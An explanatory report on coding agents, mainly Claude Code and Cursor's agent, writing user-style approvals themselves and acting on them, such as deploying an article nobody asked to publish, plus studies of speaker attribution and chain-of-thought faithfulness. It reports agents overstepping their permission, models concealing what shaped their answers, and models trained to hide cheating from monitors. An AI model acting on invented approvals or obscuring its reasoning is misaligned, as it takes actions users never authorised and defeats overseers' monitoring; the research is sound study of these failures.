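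A thread on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, has similar reports. Two people had left Claude Code to monitor training runs. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message that began with "Human:". Some of these messages contained instructions to monitor the runs differently, and it followed them. This happened with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Another user in the thread had seen the error in late March with Opus 4.6. Claude asked whether to commit its changes and update a project instructions file. After a notice appeared that a background agent had finished, Claude wrote "Yes, please commit" and specified what the file should say. The user interrupted and denied typing this. Claude agreed to disregard the message, but said it had "appeared as if it came from you".

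None of this shows how common the error is. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not again for months, and suspects that people notice it only when Claude gives itself permission to do something bad. One LessWrong commenter worries that a model could invent permission to skip a test and so cheat without seeming to disobey. If Dwyer is right about what people notice, though, invented permission will be more common in the published cases than it is across all instances of the error.

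### How a model knows who is speaking

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one stream of tokens. The software adds *role tags*, markers that open and close each turn and name its speaker. The usual roles are "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model.

A LessWrong commenter illustrates this with Qwen 3. The system turn tells the model that it is a cat, the user says hello, the model meows, and the user asks for a simple explanation of language models. Without the tags marking each turn, these would be a few sentences with no sign that they formed a conversation. The model might well continue with more of the user's questions, because it originally learned to predict all kinds of text, including what users write.

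A model normally ends its reply with a closing marker, and the software then stops it and waits for the user. If the model writes a sentence in the user's voice instead of the marker, the software lets it keep writing. The sentence is still part of the assistant's turn, but it reads like the start of the user's.

The model has no separate record of what it wrote. According to Anthropic's *Messages examples*, the developer sends the full history with each request, and the earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. When Dwyer asked about the order to deploy, Claude could rely only on the text in its context.

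A model also can't rely on the "user" tag to identify what a person typed. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (sg4tech, 2026) analyzed 88 Claude Code threads and found that a person could plausibly have typed only 13.3% of the 17,305 events with that tag. The rest were tool results or text that Claude Code had inserted, such as reminders.

### A software fault or an error of the model?

Dwyer at first blamed the software around the model, which he thought was labelling Claude's internal messages as the user's. That would explain why Claude was so confident, but its confidence is weak evidence, since a model that misread a correctly labelled conversation could be just as confident.

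After the April article drew a large audience, Dwyer added that the software might not be at fault after all. Readers had reported similar behaviour with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. It also seemed to happen more often when a conversation was nearing the model's context limit. These reports are secondhand, and the cases that Dwyer and the LessWrong users describe in detail all involve Claude.

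Claude must have written these messages, including the sentence about a captcha, because a labelling fault in the software can't generate text. It is unclear which tag the sentence had when Claude read it back. Claude was right about what its context showed if the software had filed the sentence under "user", but misread it if the sentence was still in the assistant's turn.

The late-March case suggests that Claude mistook its own message for the user's. Claude Code's display marked "Yes, please commit" with the same symbol as Claude's other messages, and marked the user's real message with a different one. But the display may not match what the model receives, and only the raw input would show whether it does.

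The maker of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, confirmed that both kinds of fault had occurred in one incident. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026) is a user's report of the incident. The agent, running Opus 4.7, offered several options, and a message in Chinese saying "I choose B" appeared, with a date, a time and the tags that Cursor puts around users' messages. The user hadn't sent it, but the agent acted on it.

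Cursor's staff found that their software was sending the model false notices that its previous response had been interrupted, and that the model was copying tags from its prompt into its own output, where the text could be mistaken for a real user message. The two faults created a loop that used up part of the customer's quota. Staff later said that newer versions had made the false interruptions much less common, but that they were still tracking the invented user messages.

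Some of the invented messages seem to take the place of a reply or result the model was expecting. In the late-March case, Claude had just asked a question, and the notice about the background agent arrived where the user's answer would normally come. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) cites a bug report in which a model invented a tool's output "and even a user instruction" when Claude Code had cancelled some of a batch of tool calls or the batch seemed to return nothing. Perhaps a model that expects a reply and gets something else sometimes writes the reply itself, but a handful of reports can't establish this.

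Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an explanation of Dwyer's cases. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a wave of complaints to three faults: a lower default level of reasoning effort, a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. It doesn't mention misattributed messages, and the earliest fault dates from March, too late to explain what Dwyer saw in January.

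Anthropic has come closest to officially acknowledging the problem in the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.205, which Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* (2026) dates to around 7–8 July 2026. According to Anthropic, notices about background tasks now include a statement that the user hasn't said anything in the meantime, so that Claude won't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The change closely fits the late-March case and suggests that Anthropic sees the wording of these notices as part of the problem, though the model may contribute too.

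### Recognising inserted text

A model that could recognise its own writing might notice when a tag was wrong. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related ability. They put text the model hadn't written into the assistant's turn and asked the model whether the words were its own.

The researchers started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbuster games, and kept those where a model gave the same answer to all seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, into the first 25 or so words of its reply, or into the conversation as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards, the model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning.

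Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of the inserted texts, depending on their position, and never disowned text it had written. So it usually accepted other people's words as its own, much as GPT-5.2 did with the nonsense replies.

The models were substantially more accurate when they could reason in writing before answering, and when the question explained in detail how text might have been inserted. In the most effective set-up, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. Warning the models before they wrote anything also helped them catch insertions, but it made them mistake more of their own text for insertions.

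Style strongly affected whether Anthropic's models disowned inserted text. They did so much more often when another model had rephrased the inserted reasoning, and less often when the text imitated their own replies. Style had little effect on whether they went along with the inserted preference. That depended mainly on whether they shared the preference. In 28% of the tests with an invented earlier reply, Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted position without recognising that it was not its own.

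Other research has found that models identify the speaker partly by writing style, even when the role tags indicate someone else. That could help explain Dwyer's case, since "Please deploy" sounds much more like a user than an assistant.

Wang and colleagues also tested models on complete records of coding work, and the models often relied on misleading cues. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in the text.

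In a better controlled test, 14 models saw the same ordinary conversations, some with one reply replaced. Opus 4.6 was the best at telling replaced replies from originals, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned that anything was wrong, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. A coding agent in the middle of a task is in a similar position, because nobody has asked it to check who wrote what.

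The study doesn't reproduce Dwyer's error, because the inserted text was always in the assistant's turn and "not me" could mean the user, another model or a piece of software. Still, if Opus 4.6 can't recognise its own successful coding work, it is unlikely to notice reliably that an order phrased like the user's was its own.

### Whose statements a model trusts

When a model mistakes its own words for the user's, the damage depends partly on how much weight it gives to what users say. Suppose a model says the passport is in the suitcase, and then the user, Maya, says it is in the desk. A model with a user bias will tend to side with Maya, while one with an assistant bias will tend to stick to its own statement.

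In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, Pan, Fan and colleagues measured this in 26 commercial and 26 open models, using a set of 8,000 conversations that they also drew on for training. The commercial models favoured the user to varying degrees. Among the open models, those trained to follow instructions had a significant user bias, while reasoning models had only a weak one.

The researchers fine-tuned models in different ways to find the cause of the user bias. Training on human preferences strengthened it, and training on reasoning traces weakened it. Targeted training could also increase or decrease the bias, and the change carried over to other kinds of conversation.

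A weaker user bias might make a model less likely to follow an instruction it had wrongly attributed to the user, but it could also make the model slower to accept a real correction from the user. The result concerns how much weight a model gives each speaker, and doesn't show that training on reasoning makes it better at telling the speakers apart.

### Meetings, dinner parties and voices

Conversations among several people test speaker attribution more directly. *M3-SLU* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings, mostly one to three minutes long, of meetings, dinner parties, chats and scenes from the television series *Friends*. It has 4,926 questions about details of the conversations and 7,947 true-or-false questions about whether the same person said or did two particular things.

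Some of the models read transcripts instead of listening. With a perfect transcript that labelled every speaker, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 95.8% of the questions about details, but only 57.9% of those about whether two speakers were the same, where guessing would get half right. Mistral 7B scored 87.2% and 54.1%. This part of the study is closest to a coding agent's situation, because the labels were correct and the model only had to use them.

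Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model got the best score on the same-speaker questions, 65.4%. It worked from an error-prone automatic transcript, yet it beat smaller models that had a perfect one. Kwon and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will solve the problem, but they didn't test the largest models or written reasoning. Written reasoning looks well suited to these questions, since a model could write down the label on each of the two statements and compare them.

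Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did compare models with and without reasoning in *HEAR Who Said What*, using 887 recordings with about four speakers each. Their reasoning questions come in pairs, each question with its own recording. In the second recording, one of the sentences is spoken in a different speaker's cloned voice. The words stay the same, but the correct answer changes, so a model that guesses the speaker from the words alone will get at least one of the two questions wrong.

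Many models guessed from the words. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96.2% of the questions about which sentences came from the same person, but got both versions right in only 47.6% of pairs.

The table compares the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni with A2R, which Lee and colleagues trained from the non-reasoning version. The rows marked "pairs" count a pair only if both answers are right, and the last three rows come from other benchmarks.

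| Task | Guessing | Qwen3-Omni, no reasoning | Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | A2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which voice said this sentence? | 20% | 26.1% | 45.0% | 80.1% |
| Which sentence did this voice say? | 20% | 28.9% | 34.6% | 70.1% |
| What else did the same person say? (pairs) | 4% | 8.6% | 17.3% | 70.8% |
| How many people said it, or who spoke most? (pairs) | 4% | 5.7% | 27.5% | 47.4% |
| What did this person say first, last or next? (pairs) | 4% | 15.7% | 12.2% | 66.9% |
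| Whose preference is it? | 50% | 61.3% | 67.1% | 97.7% |
| Questions on exam dialogues | 50% | 65.6% | 54.8% | 88.2% |
| Which player is the spy? | 23.8% | 29.2% | 17.2% | 48.2% |

The Qwen version that reasons did better than the other version on five of the eight tasks and worse on three. The two versions were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a trace. The version that reasons was still far behind A2R.

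A2R first writes a transcript that labels each speaker, then reasons from it. During training, Lee and colleagues rewarded A2R for both an accurate transcript and the right answer. When they rewarded only the answer, results were worse, and the model kept track of people with descriptions such as "high pitch", which are easier to confuse than "Speaker 1".

Prompting untrained models to use the same labels didn't help. A2R did slightly worse when made to skip the transcript, but it still beat the other models on most of the benchmarks. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the model to connect voices with words, and the transcript added a little. A coding agent doesn't have to recognise voices, so a written record could help it more, or could be unnecessary.

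### Quoting the person who gave permission

Before publishing Dwyer's article, Claude could have written in its trace that the user had asked for a preview and a list of errors, and that nobody had asked it to deploy anything. To do that, it would have had to distinguish the user's messages from its own. But Claude got the author wrong even when Dwyer asked directly about the "Please deploy" message, so it might also have attributed those words to the user in a trace written a moment earlier.

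No published study appears to test whether quoting the user prevents this error in coding agents. The nearest evidence is from HEAR, where writing down who said what helped a model trained to do it, but prompting alone did not help.

A trace also gives the model more of its own text to misattribute, a risk that Laban and colleagues saw in long replies too. Many steps later, the model could mistake a guess such as "the user probably wants this online today" for an instruction. Long sessions contain the most text of this kind, and Dwyer's readers reported the most trouble in them. Deleting old traces would remove that risk, but also any accurate note of who had approved what.

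An exact quotation is useful because an ordinary program can search for it in the messages the user typed. Such a search would have found no "Please deploy" from Dwyer. It would still accept a real quotation that the model had applied to the wrong thing, such as an approval from the day before for a different website.

Anthropic has mainly worked on the software around the model. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a review of the releases from late May to mid-July, describes several such changes. A message from another session no longer carries the user's permissions. Scheduled tasks can give Claude work, but in automatic mode they can't approve an action that is waiting for permission. An agent that assigns work to other agents can't approve their actions on the user's behalf either. These rules depend on where a message came from, not on how much it sounds like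 the user.

Claude Code also no longer puts everything under the "user" tag. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how software can add an instruction partway through a conversation under the "system" tag. LiteLLM (2026), whose software connects applications to models, reports that Claude Code began using this method on 28 May 2026, the day Opus 4.8 came out. The "user" tag should become a better sign that a person is speaking, since fewer automatic messages will appear under it.

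Rules about permission only work where the software asks for permission. Dwyer usually ran Claude with those checks switched off, so Claude could have published the article no matter who it thought had given the order.

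## Altered and shortened traces: whether the answer depends on the text

If a coding agent writes in its trace that the user asked only for a preview, and then publishes the article anyway, the trace did not prevent the mistake. Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a trace by changing the trace and having the model answer again.

A model might be asked who wanted to apologise in the sentence "Pamela phoned Valerie because she wanted to apologise for missing the party." It might write, "Someone phoned in order to apologise. Pamela made the call. So 'she' is Pamela," and then answer "Pamela".

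Suppose the prompt also mentions that a professor thinks the answer is Pamela, and the model chose her for that reason. The trace is unfaithful because it cites only the phone call. But the model may still rely on the name "Pamela" in the trace when it answers, so an unfaithful trace can carry the right referent. Now suppose there is no professor, and the model worked out the referent from the phone call while reading the prompt. The trace is then accurate but may have no effect on the answer. A trace can repair an error only if the answer depends on it, whether or not it is faithful, though faithfulness matters to anyone who wants to trust the explanation.

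In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models multiple-choice questions and added a cue to some prompts, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. They then fed each model its own trace one step at a time and measured how likely it was to give its final answer. In small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, confidence in the cued answer often rose during traces that never mentioned the cue. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that isn't distilled, confidence was high from the start and barely moved, even when the trace gave the cue as the reason for the answer.

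The distilled models relied on their traces most. Writing a trace changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for the other reasoning models. Gautam's pronoun study used the same DeepSeek series, so the plausible chains in that study may well have influenced the models' answers, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test pronouns.

### Four tests

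Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set out four ways to alter a trace. Applied to Pamela and Valerie, they look like this:

| Test | What the model reads before it answers | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | "Someone phoned in order to apologise." | If the model already answers "Pamela", the rest of the trace didn't change its answer. |
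| Insert an error | "Someone phoned in order to apologise. Valerie made the call." The model then continues the trace. | If it answers "Valerie", the answer followed the trace. |
| Paraphrase | "The caller had an apology to make." The model then continues the trace. | If accuracy holds up, the exact wording didn't matter. |
| Use filler | A row of dots | If accuracy holds up, the model didn't need the words. |

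In the second test, the tester changes the step about the phone call and lets the model draw the conclusion. Changing the last sentence to "So 'she' is Valerie" would probably change the answer too, but only because the model can copy a name it has just read.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the original sentence is still in the prompt. A model can use its trace and still correct the false claim that Valerie made the call by checking it against that sentence.

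Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged four sentences. On three sets of school science questions, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but on algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time. In one algebra problem, the researchers changed a figure in the trace from 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% instead of the correct 7.2%. Its result wasn't among the options, and it chose 4.67%.

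Filler did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased traces worked about as well as the originals, so the benefit seems to have come from the meaning of the text. Similarly, in the Self-Notes experiments, underscores helped little compared with real notes.

Writing a trace did not always improve accuracy, even when the answers depended on it. On a set of logic questions, the answers depended heavily on the traces, but accuracy rose by only one point. On a task of choosing how a text continues, writing a trace lowered accuracy by almost five points, although answers depended on the trace more in this task than in four tasks where traces helped.

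In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), errors in the reasoning changed the final answer much more often when models answered a series of smaller questions than when they wrote one continuous chain. For the pronoun example, a model might ask itself who phoned, and then who had a reason to apologise.

### Pronouns, shuffled objects and brackets

Few of these tests involve reference. The most relevant results come from Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). They collected questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They then altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue.

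The questions included Disambiguation QA, in which the model must identify whom a pronoun refers to, and a task about people swapping objects. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 33.6% of 417 attempts on pronouns and 18.5% of 507 attempts on swaps. The figure was 40.9% across BIG-Bench Hard, the collection that includes both tasks, and 3.9% on school maths problems.

The figures for pronouns and swaps are probably too high. Two people checked 35 BIG-Bench Hard attempts that the software had labelled as following the error, and agreed with only 60% of the labels. In the rest, the model had not followed the error and the software had misjudged its answer. If the same proportion applied to both tasks, the true figures would be about 20% and 11%, but the sample is too small for a firm estimate.

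In most attempts, therefore, the answer didn't follow the false step. The study can't reliably show whether the model ignored the step or corrected it. Jia and Mu had another language model sort these attempts, and the share it labelled as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they instructed it.

The low figure for swaps is surprising, given how much written steps helped Llama 3 70B with a similar task. One reason may be that Jia and Mu kept only questions the model had answered correctly. The full list of swaps also stayed in the prompt, so the model could redo the step.

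The model followed errors in the trace more often in subjects where it normally scored lower. It followed the error 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology, where it normally scored 93%, and 52.2% of the time in college mathematics, where it normally scored 36%. A written trace is thus most likely to determine the answer when the model is least able to answer correctly without it and least likely to write a correct one.

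On BIG-Bench Hard, Jia and Mu found that a distilled DeepSeek model followed the errors they introduced only 16.8% of the time, compared with 65.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. But they altered the numbered steps that the DeepSeek model wrote after its reasoning trace and left the trace unchanged, so this result provides little evidence about whether its answers depended on the trace.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure how confident a model is as well as what it answers. They take the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its highest score for any other, divided by a constant that makes models comparable. If the gap is LD_clean with the original trace and LD_corrupt with an altered one, their measure of dependence is

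100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

Suppose the gap in favour of "Pamela" is 4 with the original trace and 1 after the tester writes that Valerie made the call. The result is 75. If the gap instead grows to 6, the false step has made the model more confident of the right answer, and the result is −50.

This happened with Gemma 2 9B on a set of logic problems, where it answered 99% correctly but had an average score of −52.5. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.3 on the same problems, so two models can write similar steps but depend on them to very different degrees.

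Ye and colleagues also tested whether models can keep count of open brackets, a simple kind of state tracking. A probe could read the count from Gemma's internal representations with 82% accuracy. Yet Gemma failed to use this information when it wrote out its reasoning, and got none of the answers right.

The file-lock experiments, in which dots were no substitute for the model's own reasoning, remain the clearest evidence of dependence in state tracking.

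Stricter tests check whether the answer changes in the way the edit predicts. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced intermediate numbers in written calculations, and the final results often changed accordingly. A similar test for pronouns could involve three people. If a tester replaces Pamela with Valerie in the written reasoning, the answer should change to Valerie. An answer naming the third person would suggest that the edit had merely confused the model.

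None of these studies changes a trace's record of who said what.

### When the answer stops changing

A trace can also be longer than the answer requires. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped models after every sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. This gives answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ comes before any reasoning and Aₙ comes after the whole trace.

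They tested four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on four tasks: answering multiple-choice questions, solving maths problems, writing a search query and choosing a tool from a list. The table shows two of the models, with GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort. The last column covers only traces in which the answer changed at least once.

| Task | Answer never changed: Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B | Share of the trace written after the last change: Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B |
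|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6%, 56.1% | 35.7%, 47.0% |
| Maths | 19.4%, 9.9% | 42.6%, 39.5% |
| Search query | 53.5%, 74.7% | 64.7%, 19.4% |
| Choice of tool | 97.7%, 87.3% | 41.3%, 53.1% |

Datta and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. But the 32% covers very different tasks. The model changed its answer on about four in five maths questions but hardly ever when choosing a tool.

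Much of the later text was unnecessary. Using a probe to choose where Qwen3-4B should stop saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. Even on much harder questions, including problems from a 2026 maths competition, the models wrote between 32% and 67% of their reasoning after the last change.

The model may not have settled on its answer at the last change, which can be identified only in hindsight. Later sentences may have been checks that could have changed the answer but didn't. On maths problems, the models also switched briefly to another answer and back about three to six times per trace. An answer that stays the same may also be wrong, since the reasoning may have failed to correct an early mistake.

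Tasks about reference could fall anywhere in this range. Choosing an object from a shop's list resembles choosing a tool, so the answer might be fixed from the start. But in the shop experiments, reasoning greatly reduced the number of wrong objects that models named.

Other researchers look for early decisions by training probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal representations. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) shows how this can mislead. A model that is about to write "Valerie" has to represent that name, even if it goes on to reject her as the answer. A probe that finds "Valerie" at that point may be detecting the next word rather than a decision.

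Han and colleagues tested this with puzzles that offer several candidates. They looked at the moment just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, and used only traces that hadn't yet named the right one. One probe predicted the next name with 96.6% accuracy. Another predicted the final answer with 22.1% accuracy, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

In another experiment, where Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to detect than the next candidate. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so Han and colleagues can't say why the results differ. Datta and colleagues measured early answers by asking the model for them, which avoids this problem. But a model interrupted just after writing "Valerie" might be more likely to answer "Valerie", which could explain some of the brief switches.

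### Influences that go unmentioned

Researchers usually test faithfulness by introducing something that influences the model's answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. Lanham and colleagues describe an early test by Turpin and colleagues from 2023, in which the prompt contained solved examples that biased the model towards a particular answer. The model gave that answer, but its reasoning gave a different explanation and never mentioned the examples.

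Reasoning models have the same weakness. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested whether such models' written reasoning mentions the hints they use. According to Jia and Mu, the reasoning did so less than 20% of the time.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether models' answers depend on their reasoning traces and whether the models disclose that influence. They asked three open reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted into the trace an instruction to leave out an item that the model almost always included. One version gave a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The extreme version expressed hatred of humans. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing.

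| Model | Kept the item: no insertion, plausible reason, extreme reason | Admitted the influence: plausible reason, extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7%, 43.6%, 26.4% | 35.3%, 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8%, 7.1%, 8.1% | 70.9%, 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6%, 13.9%, 7.8% | 14.2%, 1.0% |

The lists clearly depended on the traces, but the models often gave other explanations, such as wanting a diverse range of fields. Some of the follow-up questions seem to have been about items the model had kept, which would make the admission rates slightly too low. The lists are also a matter of opinion, so a model has less reason to resist an instruction to omit Einstein than to resist a false claim about who phoned whom, which the prompt contradicts.

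Hao and colleagues also put the same instruction, to leave out Lincoln, in three places. When it was in the user's message, the model attributed it to the user. When it was in the system prompt, which held the developer's instructions, the model described it as part of the assistant's thinking. When it was in the trace, the model adopted it as its own view. This is the closest any of these tests comes to speaker attribution, but it is only a case study. It shows that a text's position affects whom a model attributes it to, but not whether a correct note about the speaker would prevent an error like the one that led to the publication of Dwyer's article.

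Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that penalising a model during training for what it wrote in its reasoning could lead it to hide its cheating instead of stopping. They recommend against strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning. A model trained this way might still use its trace to get the referent right, but the trace would be a poor guide to why the model chose that referent.

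*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that tests with planted hints are too strict, because a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. One of its tests replaces each trace that omits the hint with three dots, and counts the original trace as faithful if the answer changes. But by this report's definitions, this test measures dependence. Removing the trace could change the answer "Pamela" even if the trace had concealed the professor's influence.

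### Models that reason without being asked

Comparing answers with and without a trace is difficult because the model may reason even in its "direct" answer, although the method seems simpler than altering the trace. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing prevented this.

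Many models write out reasoning even when told not to. When 29 open models were told not to show any working under any circumstances, they still gave long answers (more than 16 tokens) to a third of school maths questions. On maths problems, about two thirds of long answers contained reasoning, while almost none of the short ones did.

Ariel and colleagues therefore compared two kinds of direct answer. For a *requested* answer, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For a *forced* answer, they used a prefilled response that opened the answer, and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. These are the results for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off:

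| Questions | Requested answers that were long | Gain from step-by-step reasoning over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 76% | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |
| Competition maths | 79% | 2.7 points | 16.0 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 points | 16.2 points |

On competition maths, a reader of the first comparison would conclude that written reasoning hardly helps this model. In fact, the model was already reasoning in most of its supposedly direct answers. If long answers are as accurate as answers with step-by-step reasoning, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then

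gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

where w is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max, this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The formula failed on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Many of the answers there are long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning.

Across the 29 open models, the choice between requested and forced direct answers reversed which of two models gained more from reasoning in about one pair in five. It also changed whether solved examples appeared to help. Showing models five examples with only the answers lowered accuracy on school maths by 5.67 points when they gave requested answers, but raised it by 2.87 points when they gave forced ones. With requested answers, the examples almost stopped the models from reasoning unasked, which hid the examples' benefit.

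Comparisons that let a model reason without being asked will therefore tend to understate the effect of a trace, whether it helps or harms. GPT-4o's perfect "direct" score on the swaps is an example, because the model was writing out steps anyway. The problem is smaller where researchers left no room for reasoning, as in the shop prompts and the file-lock test with dots. Switching off a model's reasoning mode is less reliable, because some models still reason in their visible replies.

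Forced answers also have a drawback, because starting a model's reply and cutting it short can change how it answers. They are also becoming harder to obtain. Ariel and colleagues note that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. Newer Claude models also reject prefilled responses, so outside researchers can't use this method on them.
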